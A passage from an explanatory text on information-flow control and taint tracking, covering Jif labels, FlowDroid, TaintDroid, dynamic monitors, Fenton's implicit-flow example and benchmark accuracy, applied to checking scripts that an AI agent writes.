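An analysis that gives `tidy` a single label for all its uses has to treat its result as private, because one call passes in the date of birth, and so it rejects the email. A *context-sensitive* analysis treats the two calls separately and can label `question` public. Denning and Denning found this problem in library procedures, which had to accept data with any label and so returned everything at the highest one. Compiling a separate version for every combination of labels would work but could need very many versions. They preferred to require that a procedure's results depend only on its inputs and public data, and that it write nowhere else. The compiler can then join the labels of the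 actual arguments at each call, as it does for an addition.

### Labels with owners

The schemes so far assume that everyone accepts the same label for a piece of data. Myers and Liskov wanted labels for people who don't trust one another. In their example, Bob prepares his taxes with WebTax, a program from a firm called Preparer. Bob does not want WebTax to leak his income, and Preparer does not want it to leak the firm's secret database of tax-saving methods.

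In their *decentralized label model*, a label is a set of policies, each of which names an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. Bob's figures carry {Bob: Bob}, and the database carries {Preparer: Preparer}. The join is the union of the two sets, so anything that WebTax computes from both carries

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}.

A reader must satisfy every policy, so at this stage nobody may read the result, not even Bob. Only code with an owner's authority can relax that owner's policy. Preparer gives WebTax the authority to remove the firm's policy from the finished form, which Bob can then read. WebTax has no authority to remove Bob's policy, so it cannot send his figures over an open network. A single merged list of readers would not record who had imposed which restriction, so the system could not let each owner relax only their own.

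Owners and readers can be individuals, groups or roles, and one can have the right to *act for* another, as a manager might for her staff. Data labelled L₁ may flow to a place labelled L₂ if every policy I in L₁ has a matching policy J in L₂ that satisfies two conditions:

- the owner of J is the owner of I or can act for that owner;
- everyone who may read under J may also read under I.

A single J has to meet both conditions, even if several policies together seem strict enough. Suppose the user's policy allows only the airline to read her booking, and someone proposes replacing it with two policies, also hers. One allows the airline and a hotel chain, and the other allows the airline and an insurer. Today only the airline is allowed by both. But if a holding company later gains the right to act for the hotel chain and the insurer, both policies will allow it too, although the original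 policy would have excluded it. The rule rejects the replacement because the compiler may check a program before anyone knows about the holding company.

Myers and Liskov built the model into Jif, an extension of the programming language Java. A Jif type combines an ordinary type with a label in braces. The branch in the check-in script might look like this, with 1 standing for "minor":

```java
int{user: user, airline, mail} birthYear = readBirthYear();
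int{} minor = 0;
if (birthYear > 2008) {
    minor = 1;    // rejected
}
```

The empty label in `int{}` makes `minor` public. Inside the branch, the program-counter label is the same as the label of `birthYear`. Information with that label may not flow to a public variable, so the compiler rejects the marked line. The code compiles if the programmer declares the variable as `int{birthYear} minor`, which means "at least as restricted as `birthYear`". The compiler then stops the program from sending `minor` to anyone outside the list.

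Labeling every variable would be tedious, so Jif infers many of the labels. In Myers and Liskov's example of a method that checks passwords, the programmer adds only three annotations: a label on the stored passwords, a statement of the method's authority, and a marked release of the yes-or-no answer. A variable's label never changes in Jif, so the checking is flow-insensitive in that respect. However, methods can be generic in the labels of their arguments, which solves the library problem without multiple versions of each method. Error handling still takes extra work. The password method has to handle two errors that can never occur in it, because the compiler does not try to prove that they can't.

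Jif can also handle facts known only at run time, such as who owns the address on the airline's page. A program can test whether one party acts for another, and the compiler assumes that it does when checking the branch that runs if the test succeeds. A check-in script could therefore include the email only in the branch where the owner of `address` acts for the airline. The compiler also checks that the test's outcome does not leak information. These features made Jif far more usable than the small language of 1996, but also harder to reason about. In 2000, Myers and Liskov did not yet have a proof that the full language enforces noninterference.

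### Searching existing code for leaks

Most programs have no labels, and few companies would rewrite theirs in Jif. *Static taint analysis* works on unmodified code. Someone lists the functions that produce sensitive data and those that send data out, and the tool searches for paths from one to the other. It typically follows explicit flows and produces a list of suspected leaks for a person to examine. This takes much less work than labelling a program, but an empty list gives weaker assurance than satisfying Volpano's rules does.

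FlowDroid, which Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues presented in *FlowDroid* (2014), applies this approach to Android apps. It first has to work out where an app starts. An ordinary script runs from first line to last, but Android calls different parts of an app when the user opens a screen, taps a button or switches away. According to *I know what leaked in your pocket* (2014), FlowDroid generates an artificial main method that accounts for all combinations of these calls, then analyses the app as if it were one program. It takes its lists of sources and sinks from SuSi, a tool that classifies Android's functions automatically. Generated code is easier to analyse in these respects, because an agent's script usually has a single starting point and a short list of tools.

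FlowDroid follows data through function calls using a method called IFDS, which searches for paths in a graph. Each node combines a place in the program with a fact, such as "`text` contains private data here". An arrow joins two nodes if executing a statement carries the fact from one place to the next. A path from a source to a node where private data reaches a sink is a suspected leak. A path that enters `tidy` from the first call must return to that call, so the analysis does not confuse the birthday with the baggage question. The method is also flow-sensitive because each fact belongs to a particular place in the program.

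Private data often sits in one field of a larger object. If `form.dob` contains a date of birth and `form.seat` a seat number, a *field-sensitive* analysis such as FlowDroid's can mark only the first as private. A name like `form.dob` is an *access path*. Some data structures, such as a chain of records in which each points to the next, allow paths of unlimited length. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) handles these by limiting paths to a fixed length.

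Two names for the same object, known as *aliases*, are harder:

```python
draft = form
form.dob = dob
email.send(to=address, body=draft.dob)
```

`draft.dob` contains the date of birth even though no line assigns anything to it, because `draft` and `form` refer to one object. FlowDroid follows private data forwards through the program and searches backwards for aliases, according to *DroidMark* (2018), a malware detector built on it. In this example, the backward search starts where the date is stored in `form.dob`, finds the earlier line `draft = form`, and adds `draft.dob` to the data that the forward search follows. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* instead first computes which objects each name might refer to. A store into `form.dob` then taints every access path that might be the same location. This errs on the side of caution, since two names that might refer to one object may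 never do so in a real run.

Such precision takes a lot of computation. *IFDS Taint Analysis with Access Paths* (2021) gives the worst-case running time of FlowDroid's method as proportional to E × D³, where E is the number of arrows between program steps and D is the number of facts to track, so doubling the facts can multiply the running time by eight. The paper rates FlowDroid's scalability as low and proposes a faster method that gives up full alias analysis. That rating comes from the designers of a competing method, and a tool that ignores aliases will miss the leak through `draft`.

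Pysa, the taint analysis in the Python type checker Pyre, works from declared sources and sinks and uses function summaries. A summary records what a function does with data, so that the tool need not analyse its body again at every call. Suppose a script contains this helper:

```python
def notify(recipient, text):
    email.send(to=recipient, body=text)
```

The summary of `notify` would record that both arguments reach an email. When the tool finds `notify(address, str(dob))`, it can connect the private source to the sink using only the summary. For an agent, one set of declarations could cover `store.read`, `email.send` and the other tools in every script the model writes.

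A taint analysis of the original check-in script, which copies the date of birth into the email, would report a path from the first line to the last. It would report this path even if the page listed only the airline's own address, because the address is unknown until the script fetches the page.

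## How are labels tracked while a program runs?

A monitor that follows the script as it runs can avoid this false positive. By the time the script reaches `email.send`, it has fetched the page and `address` has a value, so the monitor can check who owns that particular address.

The monitor keeps a label next to every value. `store.read` returns the date of birth with its list of permitted readers attached. Each time the script computes a new value, the monitor labels the result with the join of the inputs' labels. At `email.send`, it compares the label of `body` with the owner of the address.

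Labels that travel with values are flow-sensitive without any extra analysis. When a script reuses `text` for the baggage question, the new value has its own label. But the monitor must do some work at every instruction. It also detects errors late, so a script may already have made several tool calls when the monitor stops it.

### TaintDroid

In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) built a tracker of this kind for Android phones. Android users could choose whether an app had access to their location, but they couldn't tell whether the app then passed it to an advertiser. The phone ran most app code in an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time. Enck and colleagues modified the interpreter to carry labels, so they didn't need the apps' source code or the developers' cooperation.

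TaintDroid stores a 32-bit tag beside each variable in memory. Each bit stands for one kind of private data, such as location or phone number, and the join of two tags is their union. The main propagation rules are these:

| Instruction | New tag |
|---|---|
| `x = 5` | `x` gets an empty tag |
| `x = y` | `x` gets the tag of `y` |
| `x = y + z` | `x` gets the tags of `y` and `z` |
| `a[i] = x` | `a` keeps its tag and adds the tag of `x` |
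| `x = a[i]` | `x` gets the tags of `a` and `i` |

The last rule includes the index because programs often use arrays as translation tables. If a script looks up `MONTHS[dob.month]` and gets "March", the word comes from a public list but reveals the birth month. The rule for storing a value omits the index, so TaintDroid leaves `seen` untagged after the assignment `seen[dob.year] = 1`, which the Dennings' compiler checks.

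Each array has only one tag, which saves memory but causes false positives, because after an app stores one private value in an array, everything it reads from that array counts as private. Each file and each message between apps also has only one tag. For messages, this is partly for security, because a dishonest receiver could otherwise lose some of the tags by unpacking the contents in a different arrangement.

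Some library functions run as machine code outside the interpreter, so TaintDroid cannot track tags inside them. It updates the tags when such a function returns, usually by giving the result the tags of all the arguments. This rule automatically covered 913 of the 2,844 functions in the main category. The rest could lose tags unless someone described their data flows by hand. TaintDroid also blocks machine code bundled with an app, which at the time affected about one in twenty popular apps.

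TaintDroid's sink is the network. When tagged data leaves the phone, TaintDroid records the tag, the app and the destination, but does not block the message.

To test TaintDroid, Enck and colleagues took 1,100 popular free apps and found 358 that requested internet access together with location, camera or audio data. They picked 30 of these at random and used them by hand for slightly over 100 minutes in total. The apps opened 1,130 network connections, and TaintDroid flagged 105 of them. The researchers judged 37 to be clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes without showing an advertisement. Seven sent the phone's unique device number to their own servers without disclosing this in a licence agreement. Two sent the phone number and SIM card identifiers,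 and one of these did so right after installation, before the user had opened it.

Enck and colleagues found no false positives among the flagged connections, though they had to infer this from context for 21 connections with unreadable binary contents. They had no source code, so they could not check how many leaks TaintDroid had missed. They had also disabled tracking of the IMSI, a subscriber number. It contains country and network codes that Android uses when passing other data around, so its tag spread to large amounts of unrelated information. This is a small case of *label creep*, in which restrictive labels accumulate until most data is barred from most sinks.

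Earlier trackers that followed every machine instruction made programs 2 to 20 times slower. TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14% and used 4.4% more memory. Exchanging messages between apps took 27% longer, and taking a photograph took 2.2 seconds instead of 1.7. A later journal version of *TaintDroid* reports a 32% slowdown on a processor-heavy benchmark. It also reports that a similar fraction of the apps tested in 2012 potentially misused private data.

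TaintDroid tracks only explicit flows, so at best it can provide explicit secrecy. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app could use branches to send out private data. TaintDroid also loses track of data that leaves the phone and comes back in a reply, a problem that GAAP's log of past disclosures is meant to solve.

### Fenton's example

Suppose a monitor keeps a program-counter (pc) label. Whenever an assignment executes, the monitor gives the assigned variable the join of the new value's label and pc, which looks like Denning's rule applied at run time. The following script, in which `address` belongs to a stranger, defeats the monitor.

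```python
flag = False
note = "minor"
if dob.year > 2008:
    flag = True
if not flag:
    note = "adult"
email.send(to=address, body=note)
```

For a user born in 2012, the run goes like this:

| Line | What happens | `flag` afterwards | `note` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flag = False` | assigns | False, public | not yet set |
| `note = "minor"` | assigns | False, public | "minor", public |
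| `if dob.year > 2008: flag = True` | assigns under a private pc | True, **private** | "minor", public |
| `if not flag: note = "adult"` | skips the assignment | True, private | "minor", public |
| `email.send(...)` | sends "minor" | True, private | "minor", public |

For a user born in 1990, the two branches swap roles:

| Line | What happens | `flag` afterwards | `note` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
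| `flag = False` | assigns | False, public | not yet set |
| `note = "minor"` | assigns | False, public | "minor", public |
| `if dob.year > 2008: flag = True` | skips the assignment | False, **public** | "minor", public |
| `if not flag: note = "adult"` | assigns under a public pc | False, public | "adult", public |
| `email.send(...)` | sends "adult" | False, public | "adult", public |

The stranger learns the correct age group in both cases, and the monitor allows this because `note` is labeled public both times. The error occurs at the first branch in the second table. `flag` is still False only because the user is not a minor, so it now contains private information. But the monitor changes labels only when an assignment executes, and none did here, so the label on `flag` stayed the same. Repeating these lines with different years would reveal the full year of birth.

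The idea comes from Fenton's *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974). Garby and colleagues credit Denning with rewriting it as an ordinary program, and they show that the same gap exists in CaMeL, a system that runs code written by an agent's model. Specialists have also overlooked the gap. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), Russo and Sabelfeld used a variant of Fenton's idea to refute a definition of secure flow that Peter Ørbæk had published in 1995.

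A static checker rejects the script because it examines both branches regardless of the date of birth. The leak also depends on labels that change. If the programmer gives `flag` a permanent public label, a monitor can stop the run at `flag = True` because the assignment would write to a public variable under a private pc. Sabelfeld and Russo, in *From dynamic to static and back*, showed that for a simple language a monitor can guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, as Denning-style static analysis does. But permanent labels bring back the false positives for reused variables such as `text`.

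### Stopping the run

In *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, Austin and Flanagan (2009) aimed to let labels change while a program runs, without static analysis, in languages like JavaScript. Their monitor stops the run if the program tries to assign to a public variable under a private pc, a rule called *no-sensitive-upgrade*. In Fenton's example, the run for the user born in 2012 stops at `flag = True`. The run for the user born in 1990 continues and sends "adult". A stranger who receives nothing can guess why, but termination-insensitive noninterference allows this kind of leak.

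The rule also stops harmless programs. Suppose a script sets `flag` to True for minors, then sets it to False for everyone and emails the result. The email is the same for every user, yet the rule still stops the script at the first assignment when the user is a minor.

Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, relaxed the rule by adding a third label, *partially leaked*, for a value that contains private information but might be labelled public in another run of the same program. Under this *permissive-upgrade* rule, `flag = True` succeeds and `flag` becomes partially leaked. The harmless script can then overwrite it and finish. Fenton's script gets one line further and stops at `if not flag`, because a program may not branch on a partially leaked value. Programs also may not call a partially leaked function or assign through a partially leaked reference. Austin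 and Flanagan prove that every run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade also finishes under permissive upgrade.

A programmer can avoid the remaining stops by adding an annotation that makes `flag` private just before the branch in every run. Both runs of Fenton's script then reach the email, but the adult's `note` is now partially leaked, so a public sink has to block it.

Austin and Flanagan propose collecting these annotations automatically. A developer would first release a version of a web application that records where annotations are missing but never stops the program and gives no security guarantee. Once few new missing annotations were being found, the developer would release the annotated version with enforcement switched on. This approach makes sense for an application with thousands of users, but is of little help for a script that a model writes for one task and that runs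 only once.

### Reading the branch that did not run

The monitor can also use static analysis. In the hybrid design by Russo and Sabelfeld, whenever a program branches on private data, the monitor scans the code of the branch that will not run and lists the variables that branch could change. When the two paths meet again, it labels those variables private.

For the user born in 1990, the monitor finds `flag = True` in the skipped branch and labels `flag` private. The second branch then runs under a private pc, so `note` becomes private too. For the user born in 2012, the assignment runs and makes `flag` private. The second branch is skipped, but the monitor scans it and labels `note` private. `note` is therefore private at the last line in both runs, and the monitor blocks sending it to the stranger.

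This approach is as strict as a flow-sensitive static analysis for branches on private data, but it is more permissive for branches on public data because the monitor can ignore the path the program did not take. If a script emails `dob` only when the page is empty, a static checker has to reject it, whereas the monitor lets it run whenever the page has text. However, the monitor needs the code of the skipped branch and a reliable list of what that branch could change. In the small language that Russo and Sabelfeld studied, a search for assignments is enough to produce this list. When two names can refer to the same object, the monitor runs into the same alias problem that makes static tools resource-intensive.

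Russo and Sabelfeld also consider whether the monitor should respond to a forbidden output by stopping the program, dropping the message, or sending a default value in its place. A default value is safe only outside branches that depend on private data. If a script emails the stranger only when the user is a minor, even a default message reveals that the branch ran, so the monitor has to drop the message or stop the program.

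### Running the program more than once

In 2010, Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed *secure multi-execution*, in which a system runs one copy of a program for each label instead of tracking labels through it. With two labels, the private copy gets the real date of birth, and only that copy may send messages to people allowed to know it. The public copy gets an invented date, such as 1 January 1970, and sends all the other messages. In Fenton's example, the public copy always sends the stranger "adult". The program's branches cannot change this, because the public copy never receives the real date.

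The time and memory needed to run every copy grow with the number of labels. A wrong policy is also harder to notice. If the user forgets to list the airline as a permitted reader, the airline receives a plausible but false date of birth, and the script finishes without an error.

*Faceted values*, a later proposal by Austin and Flanagan, achieve a similar effect in a single run. A private value has two versions, one for permitted readers and one for everybody else. For a user born in 2012, `dob.year > 2008` is True in the permitted readers' version and False in the other, so the interpreter executes the branch only for the permitted readers' version. `note` ends up as "minor" for the airline and "adult" for the stranger. The program does double work only where private data is involved, but the number of versions can multiply when a value depends on data with many different labels.

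### What no purely dynamic monitor can do

Each of the repairs that only watch a single run stops some programs that a static analysis would accept. For example:

```python
fare = "full"
if dob.year > 2008:
    fare = "child"
if fare == "child":
    fare = "child, with guardian"
email.send(to=airline_desk, body=fare)
```

This script is safe because the airline is allowed to know the date of birth. A flow-sensitive static analysis labels `fare` private after the first branch and accepts the email. But if the date of birth is a minor's, no-sensitive-upgrade stops the run at the first branch, and permissive upgrade stops it at the second.

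Russo and Sabelfeld proved that a better rule cannot solve this problem entirely. They call a monitor purely dynamic if it neither looks ahead, at instructions the program has yet to reach, nor looks aside, at branches it does not take. Their theorem says that no such monitor can meet both of these requirements:

- it is sound, in the sense of termination-insensitive noninterference for programs that send messages as they run;
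- it leaves unchanged every run of every program that a standard flow-sensitive type system, by Sebastian Hunt and David Sands, accepts.

The proof uses Fenton's example and two harmless variants of it. In variant A, the second branch does nothing, so `note` is "minor" for every user. The type system accepts A, so the monitor must let it send "minor". For a user born in 2012, the leaking script and A differ only in a branch that neither executes. A monitor that doesn't examine skipped branches must treat them alike, so it also lets the leaking script send "minor". In variant B, the first branch does nothing, so `note` is "adult" for every user. The type system accepts B too, so the monitor must let it send "adult". For a user born in 1990, the leaking script and B differ only in a skipped branch, so the monitor also lets the leaking script send "adult". The monitor is therefore unsound, because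 it allows the leaking script to send different messages for two users who differ only in their date of birth.

The theorem covers monitors that drop or replace messages as well as those that stop the program. It also holds for richer programming languages, because the same example still works in them. It does not cover monitors with permanent labels. The hybrid monitor avoids the limitation by analyzing the branch that the program does not take. Secure multi-execution does the same in effect, because the public copy may execute the branch that the private copy skips. Russo and Sabelfeld left open how many useful programs a sound purely dynamic monitor would stop.

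### One label for the whole computation

A simpler design attaches one *floating label* to the whole running computation instead of labelling separate values. The label starts as public. Each time the computation reads labelled data, its label rises to the join of its current label and the data's label. The computation may send output only to recipients that its current label allows.

LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, works this way. Such a system blocks the leak in Fenton's example because the script has to read `dob` before it can branch on it. After that read, everything the script does is treated as private, so it can't send anything to the stranger, whichever branch runs. The system needs no separate program-counter label because the floating label already covers every decision the program makes.

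The drawback affects the check-in script, which reads the date of birth before it fetches the airline's page, so the system refuses the page request. The script works if it fetches the page first and then reads the private store, and a model could learn to write it in that order. But if a script needs a second page after reading the store, the system refuses that request too, whereas labels on each value would let the script continue. LIO avoids this by running the private part as a separate computation that returns a labelled result, so the main computation keeps its low label until it opens that result.

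In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn that naively letting the labels on stored data change during a run can expose a high-bandwidth covert channel in a purely dynamic system. They designed an extension of LIO that handles changing labels safely.

Operating systems can apply labels at a similar scale. Asbestos and HiStar, two research systems of the 2000s, label each process (a running program) and control its communication by Denning's lattice rules. Flume provides similar protection on top of a conventional operating system. The operating system doesn't need to analyze the program's instructions, so it can confine machine code that TaintDroid wouldn't load. Enck and colleagues object that labels on processes are too coarse to track private data within an untrusted app. Once a weather app had read the user's location, everything it sent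 would carry the same label, including both requests for the local forecast and software update checks unrelated to the location.

### Code that appears during the run

Static analysis requires the program text in advance, but some programs do not have a complete text until they run. An older example is JavaScript's `eval` function, which executes a string as code. A web page can assemble that string from user input or download it from an advertiser. A monitor inside the interpreter handles the new instructions like any others because it labels values as the program produces them. Sabelfeld and Russo write that the permissiveness of dynamic enforcement is especially important for freshly generated code.

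Static analysis can still do some of the checking. The method in *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (Chugh, Meister and colleagues, 2009) analyses as much as possible in advance and leaves small residual checks for the code that a page loads only while it runs. On large real websites, these checks were orders of magnitude faster than checking the entire code.

An agent's script falls between these cases. Its full text usually exists before the first line runs, so a hybrid monitor can scan the branches that a run skips. But the work of a static analysis is normally spread over many runs of one program, and an agent may run each script only once. Russo and Sabelfeld note that analysing code on the fly often adds more overhead than light monitoring. And if a script requests more code from a model and executes it, that code can only be analysed during the run.

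## How often does flow tracking miss leaks or flag harmless flows?

Flow tracking can miss a leak or flag a harmless flow. Most measurements of these errors come from static taint analysis of Android apps, for which researchers built shared collections of test programs in the 2010s.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a researcher runs a taint analysis on a few check-in scripts and already knows which of their flows are leaks. The results below are invented:

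| Flow | Leak? | Reported? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth emailed to an advertiser | yes | yes | true positive |
| Passport number posted to a public calendar | yes | yes | true positive |
| Booking reference sent in a stranger's web request | yes | yes | true positive |
| Age group revealed by a branch | yes | no | false negative |
| Date of birth compressed, then emailed to a stranger | yes | no | false negative |
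| Baggage question stored beside the date of birth | no | yes | false positive |
| Fixed greeting emailed to the airline | no | no | true negative |

*Precision* is the share of reported flows that are leaks, and *recall* is the share of leaks that the tool reports. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3 / 4 = 75%,

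recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3 / 5 = 60%.

Many studies combine precision and recall into an *F-measure*, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 67% here. It gives a missed leak and a false positive similar weight, although a missed leak discloses the user's data and a false positive only interrupts her. It also ignores true negatives. *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim, 2018) gives an example from the aliasing category of DroidBench, a public collection of small test apps. The category has one leak and three harmless cases, and a tool that misses the leak scores zero even if it judges the other three correctly.

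Some false positives are flows that no run can carry out, such as an email that a script sends only if a page is both empty and not empty. A more precise analysis can remove many of these. Other false positives are flows that do occur but reveal nothing worth protecting. In *Analyzing the Analyzers*, Qiu, Wang and Rubin (2018) found that the tool Amandroid treats everything in a phone's location record as private, so it flags an app that logs only the time of the reading. A more precise analysis would not help here, because the time does reach the log. To prevent the false positive, someone has to label the coordinates and the time separately.

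Test collections differ in what they count as a leak. In *TaintBench*, Luo, Pauck and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier collection of commercial apps for recording whether each flow was possible but not whether the data was sensitive. The same tool can therefore appear more precise on one collection than on another.

### Where the errors come from

Arrays and lists are a common cause of false positives:

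```python
lines = ["Which desk handles baggage?", str(dob)]
email.send(to=address, body=lines[0])
```

The email contains only the baggage question. A tool that keeps one label for the whole list, as TaintDroid does for arrays, still reports a leak. All three tools that Qiu and colleagues tested made this mistake on a DroidBench app that checks whether a tool can distinguish array positions.

Aliases, two names for one object, can cause false positives as well as missed leaks:

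```python
draft = form
form.note = str(dob)
form.note = "Which desk handles baggage?"
email.send(to=address, body=draft.note)
```

The second assignment to `form.note` overwrites the date, so the email is harmless. But a tool may remove the private label from `draft.note` only if it can prove that `draft` and `form` are the same object. Otherwise, it has to keep the label. Luo and colleagues altered real apps so that known flows no longer occurred, to test more generally whether tools detect that private data is gone. FlowDroid still reported 51 of the 102 flows it had found in the original apps.

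*Reflection* means choosing a function by its name while the program runs:

```python
contact = getattr(airline, settings["contact_method"])
contact(str(dob))
```

The name comes from a settings file, so the script's text doesn't show whether the second line sends an email, posts to a public page or saves a draft. Developers use reflection to support older versions of a system and to keep code general. The FlowDroid version that Qiu and colleagues tested could follow such a call only if the name was a constant string. A tool can instead treat every matching function as a possible target, but then it reports flows that never happen.

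Native code, which runs directly on the processor, hides the steps altogether:

```python
packed = zlib.compress(str(dob).encode())
email.send(to=address, body=packed)
```

Python's `zlib` module does its compression in C, so an analysis of Python code finds no instructions to follow inside `compress`. It needs a *library model*, a description of how the function passes data from its inputs to its output. Ordinary library functions often need models too:

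```python
form.set_hint(str(dob))
email.send(to=address, body=form.get_hint())
```

`set_hint` stores the grey example text shown in an empty text box, and `get_hint` returns it. Without a model of these functions, a tool may miss the flow from one to the other. FlowDroid and Amandroid both failed to track private data through Android's versions of them. A rule like TaintDroid's gives the result of an unknown function the labels of all its inputs, which causes a false positive if the function ignores a private input.

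Callbacks are functions that a program hands to a library to call later:

```python
def on_reply(message):
    email.send(to=message.sender, body=str(dob))

mailbox.when_mail_arrives(on_reply)
```

No line of the script calls `on_reply`, so an analysis that follows only the script's own calls never reaches the email and misses the leak. A tool that assumes callbacks can run in any order may instead report sequences of events that cannot occur. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, Amandroid's errors on callbacks were nine false positives and four missed flows. According to a list of further failures published by ReSeSS, the site that hosts the study's data, FlowDroid and Amandroid both overlooked callbacks registered in fragments, which are reusable parts of an Android screen.

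Label creep can cause trouble even if every single step follows the rules. Suppose a travel agency's script checks in several customers and keeps a record of its messages:

```python
sent = []
for passenger in passengers:
    sent.append(f"Checked in. Date of birth: {passenger.dob}")
    email.send(to=passenger.email, body=sent[-1])
```

Each passenger's date of birth may go to that passenger, the airline and the mail provider. Suppose the monitor keeps one label for the whole list. After the script processes the first passenger, Ann, the permitted readers are {Ann, airline, provider}, and her email goes out. The script then adds Ben's message, and joining the two labels leaves only {airline, provider}. The monitor therefore blocks Ben's own confirmation and every later one. Using a new variable for each passenger would solve the problem here. Logs, caches and shared settings in a long-running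 program accumulate labels in the same way, but are harder to split up. Small test apps finish before much of this accumulation, called label creep, can happen, so their scores are weak evidence about it.

### From test apps to real ones

Arzt and colleagues introduced FlowDroid in 2014 together with DroidBench, a benchmark whose first version had 39 small apps. FlowDroid reached 93% recall and 86% precision on it, well ahead of two commercial tools, AppScan Source and Fortify SCA. Later papers also reported high scores for new tools, each supposedly better than its rivals.

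Qiu and colleagues, who had built none of the tools, compared three of them on equal terms. They found that earlier studies had not fully reported their settings, even though FlowDroid had 43 parameters and DroidSafe 57. They aligned the main settings as far as the tools allowed, used the same 5 sources and 11 sinks throughout, and switched off the tracking of implicit flows. Two of the researchers worked out independently which flows each app contained. The full collection had 133 apps with 142 expected flows, and 109 of the apps came from DroidBench. The table compares F-measures from earlier studies with those for the 109 DroidBench apps:

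| Tool | Earlier studies | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid with IccTA | 97% on 31 apps | 85% |
| Amandroid | 81% on 39 apps, 96% on 18 | 68% |
| DroidSafe | 91% on 94 apps | 80% |

With IccTA, an extension that follows messages between parts of an app, FlowDroid had 90% precision and 81% recall, so it missed about one flow in five. The earlier studies had mostly used smaller selections of apps, which exposed fewer failures. But scores can exaggerate a fault. DroidSafe often found the right source and sink but named the wrong function as the place where the flow began, and Qiu and colleagues counted each such report as both a false positive and a missed flow. Without this penalty, DroidSafe's score rises to 92%.

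Pauck and colleagues tested six tools in their default settings on 235 small apps and 30 real ones. They could reproduce only one of the accuracy claims they checked, FlowDroid's result on a small part of DroidBench. On the full collection, four of the tools had F-measures of about 60%, and the other two scored lower. The results varied greatly with the type of problem:

| DroidBench category | Best tool | Average of six tools |
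|---|---|---|
| Fields and objects | 100% | 75% |
| Callbacks | 90% | 62% |
| Arrays and lists | 67% | 46% |
| Aliasing | 67% | 31% |
| Reflection | 33% | 13% |
| Native code | 33% | 6% |
| Implicit flows | 0% | 0% |

One tool, DIALDroid, lowers the averages because it looks only for flows between app components. FlowDroid could track implicit flows, but this option was off by default. Pauck and colleagues also found errors in DroidBench's answers, including one leak listed for an app that had none.

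Nobody knew in advance which flows in the 30 real apps were real. Pairing every source with every sink in each app gave 841,514 possible flows, of which the tools reported 1,007. The researchers checked the 26 that more than one tool had reported and confirmed 22. FlowDroid had found all 22 and none of the four false ones. However, this check excluded any leak that every tool missed, so FlowDroid's perfect score does not measure its recall on real apps. FlowDroid also managed to analyse only 18 of the 30 apps.

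Scores on test apps are useful only as far as the apps resemble real software, a quality that *BenchPress* (2019) calls representativeness. *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the re-test by Qiu and colleagues, warns that tools are often optimised for synthetic tests, which makes the results hard to generalise. Luo and colleagues therefore built TaintBench from 39 real malicious apps and documented 203 real flows in them, and 46 that a tool should not report. Of the real flows, 175 combined several difficulties, such as a callback and a list, whereas DroidBench usually tests one at a time.

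Their scoring software could distinguish 186 of the real flows. The number that FlowDroid found depended heavily on the list of sources and sinks it received:

| Sources and sinks given to FlowDroid | 2017 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Default list | 26 (14%) | 16 (9%) |
| All those in TaintBench's documented flows | 84 (45%) | 41 (22%) |
| Only those documented for the app under test | 102 (55%) | 43 (23%) |

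With its default list, the 2017 version of FlowDroid found 55% of the flows in DroidBench but only 14% in TaintBench. The newer version did worse, partly because its analysis failed on nine apps. Surprisingly, both versions found more flows with the shorter lists for individual apps. Luo and colleagues suspect that FlowDroid stops following data when it reaches one sink and so misses another further along. True recall may be even lower, because 54 of the 203 real flows were added to the collection after the tools reported them, which favours flows that the tools can find.

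An agent's list of tools is short enough for someone to declare every tool, which makes it easier to avoid the omission that hurt FlowDroid's results the most in this test.

### Language models in the analysis

All of these tests used tools from 2019 or earlier, and programs have since begun to make a new kind of library call, a request to a language model. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary taint tools have no rules for how data flows through such a call. A tool misses leaks if it assumes that the answer contains nothing from the prompt. If it instead assumes that everything in the prompt affects the answer, it produces many false positives, because the language model may ignore some of the text or reduce a long document to "yes" or "no".

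Xu and colleagues collected 4,154 Python files that call language models. They had GPT-5.2 infer plausible prompts from the code, answer them, and classify how each inserted value affected the answer, which gave 9,083 pairs of a value and an answer. A two-stage method, which filters by these classes and then asks a language model to check, reached an F-measure of 92.3% on 353 pairs that experts had judged. The method predicts only whether a value gets through the model to its answer. A taint tool still has to follow the answer to a sink, and the older causes of error apply to that step. The score also may not carry over to real prompts, because the researchers inferred the inserted values instead of recording them from running programs.

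Language models can also help write the lists of sources and sinks. IRIS, a system that Xu and colleagues cite, uses one to infer these lists for conventional code. This addresses the weakness that TaintBench exposed, but if the model leaves out a sink, the tool silently ignores every leak through it. A person can check the list for an agent with a dozen tools, but this is much harder for a large application with many libraries.

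### The cost of tracking branches

Most of these tests left out implicit flows. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, examined what happens when a checker includes them. They applied the standard algorithm for enforcing noninterference to programs for authentication and cryptography. It found many real implicit flows but also an extremely high number of false positives. Most of these came from its cautious treatment of unchecked exceptions, errors that a programmer does not have to declare, such as using an object that doesn't exist. The check-in script could run into the same problem:

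```python
if dob.year > 2008:
    seat = guardian.seat
email.send(to=address, body="Which desk handles baggage?")
```

If `guardian` is missing, the script crashes for a minor, and the lack of an email reveals the minor's age group. A checker that covers such errors must reject the email unless it can prove that `guardian` always exists. If the script always sets `guardian` first but the checker can't prove it, the warning is a false positive. Almost any line that uses an object can cause such a warning, so a checker that is better at proving objects exist could avoid many false positives.

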